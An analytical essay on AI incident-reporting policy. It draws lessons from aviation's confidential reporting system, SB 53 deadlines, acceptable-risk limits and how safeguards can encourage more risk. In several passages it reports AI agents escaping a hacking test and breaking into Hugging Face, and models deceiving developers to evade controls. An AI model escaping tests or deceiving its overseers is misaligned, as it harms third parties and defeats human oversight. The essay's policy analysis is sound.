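Congress has not passed any of the three major bills that Transformer describes. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If developers build a new generation of models every six months, they would build three more in that time.

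### What aviation learned from near-accidents

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began soon afterwards, gave pilots and controllers a place to send such warnings. It has received more than two million reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), a study of incident reporting in nine American industries, attributes the system's success largely to trust. NASA runs the system and has no power to punish airlines or pilots. Its staff remove names from the reports, and with certain exceptions the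 aviation regulator cannot use them to penalize anyone. The designers also consulted the industry from the start.

These rules address Sagan's worry that fear of blame keeps people from reporting their mistakes. A pilot who reports an error to NASA has much less to fear from a supervisor. The system has given regulators warnings they could not get elsewhere. Nobody can say how many crashes it prevented, because aircraft, radar and training also improved over the same decades.

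The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not regulate, so it has no rules of its own to defend when it asks whether a regulator's rule contributed to a crash. It publishes its findings in full and lets outside experts and the companies involved take part. The METR and Redwood researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face break-in had less freedom, because they came by invitation and examined only part of what had happened.

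Aviation's confidential reporting system would be hard to copy. American railways got a similar one, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part. Developers compete fiercely, keep technical details secret and have almost no trade unions, whereas unions helped to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. It would also be difficult to keep reports anonymous. A report that agents had escaped from a test could come from only a handful of companies, and a manager might easily guess who wrote it. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information, an employee might not risk being identified.

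Developers have one advantage over airlines in the 1970s, which is that their computers can record nearly everything an agent does. A company could report many near-accidents from its logs without waiting for anyone to confess, though it would still need people to recognize which entries mattered.

### What a reporting deadline would catch

Laws that require incident reports usually concern serious harm. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. The term covers deaths or injuries from loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Only this last category includes near-accidents, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. The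 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test of hacking ability, so a lawyer could have argued that OpenAI did not have to report it.

Even a broader rule would have made little difference once OpenAI knew what had happened. It learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July. A 72-hour rule would have given it until 23 July, and a 15-day rule until 4 August.

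If the rules had covered the compromise that staff found on 5 July, a 72-hour report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and a 15-day report on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. New York's 72-hour deadline could therefore have produced a warning in time, but only if the official who read the report noticed a danger that OpenAI's own staff had missed. A short deadline also means that the first report will be incomplete. Wei and Heim suggest that developers report serious incidents quickly and add details later, as the European Union's AI Act allows.

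A reporting rule limited to serious harm would miss most of the incidents that developers and regulators could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event, so a rule that covered only harmful events might collect as few as one incident in 301.

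Broad or vague rules can bury officials in trivial reports, and they give companies room to argue that a rule doesn't apply. American carmakers avoided handing over documents about defects by denying that the problems concerned safety, and in one case the manufacturer later recalled cars for the same fault. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, so companies did not disclose breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

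Wei and Heim explain why one reporting system rarely works for both learning and punishment. People report more when they expect no penalty, but a regulator needs penalties to hold companies to account. In October, for example, the federal task force on AI, called the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That may get serious accidents reported, but it probably won't encourage an engineer to report an embarrassing near-accident. Aviation addressed this problem by running two systems, with compulsory reports for accidents and confidential ones for most other things. SB 53 does part of this by including a hotline through which the public can report incidents. This is useful because victims such as Hugging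 Face may notice an incident before the developer does.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Reports and audits can show how dangerous a technology is, but someone has to decide how much danger to allow. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies have taken this decision for themselves and set the limits too loosely. They write mainly about military uses of AI, where mistakes can kill people immediately.

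Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate a risk, while elected representatives and regulators decide whether the public should bear it. For nuclear power, he suggested a ceiling of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the risk of ordinary life, and a design target of about one death a year for every 100 million.

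The risks that officials might accept in an AI race far exceed these figures. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that officials might accept a 10 per cent risk of losing control. If that meant a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying over ten years, each person would face a risk of about 1 per cent a year, which is a hundred times Starr's ceiling and a million times his target.

Khlaaf and West blame this looseness partly on people who warn about extinction, because they think the warnings help justify a race with China. That is unfair to many of those people, who want stricter limits than any government has adopted. But Khlaaf and West are right that fear of a rival can make almost any risk look acceptable, and Starr set his limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

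They also object to how AI companies have used the language of safety engineering. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case has to show that a particular system, in a particular use, meets a limit that society has accepted. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. A written argument at least lets a reviewer find the weak assumption, but OpenAI still decides how much risk the argument has to rule out.

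A numerical limit would help only if someone could estimate the risk and enforce the limit. Developers cannot yet measure the risk reliably, and American officials took 22 years to enforce the nuclear safety standard of 1968. Regulators could begin with narrower military uses, such as checking targets, where the task is known and they can count errors. Even for these uses, Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do.

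### When safeguards invite more risk

Sagan thought the United States should share some safety technology with new nuclear states, as long as the technology did not also make their weapons readier to fire. He warned that broader help could backfire if it persuaded those states that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert. He expected their leaders to hide weaknesses from those offering help, and he thought efforts to improve civilian control would work best in the countries that needed them least. Voluntary AI accords have the same flaw, since a reckless developer is the least likely to sign or to show an auditor its worst problems.

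His distinction between safety and readiness applies to AI as well. Better security for a model's weights makes theft harder without making the model more useful. Better monitoring, however, lets a company trust its agents with more work and access, which is one reason companies pay for it. Suppose new monitoring cuts the chance of a serious escape from each training run to a fifth, and the developer then feels safe enough to do ten times as many runs. The total risk doubles.

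Nobody has measured how many more runs AI developers do when safeguards improve, and some extra use may be worth the extra risk. But a regulator who checks only each run's safeguards could record an improvement while the total risk grew. A limit on each developer's total yearly risk would prevent this, because a company already at the limit could do ten times as many runs only if it made each one ten times as safe.
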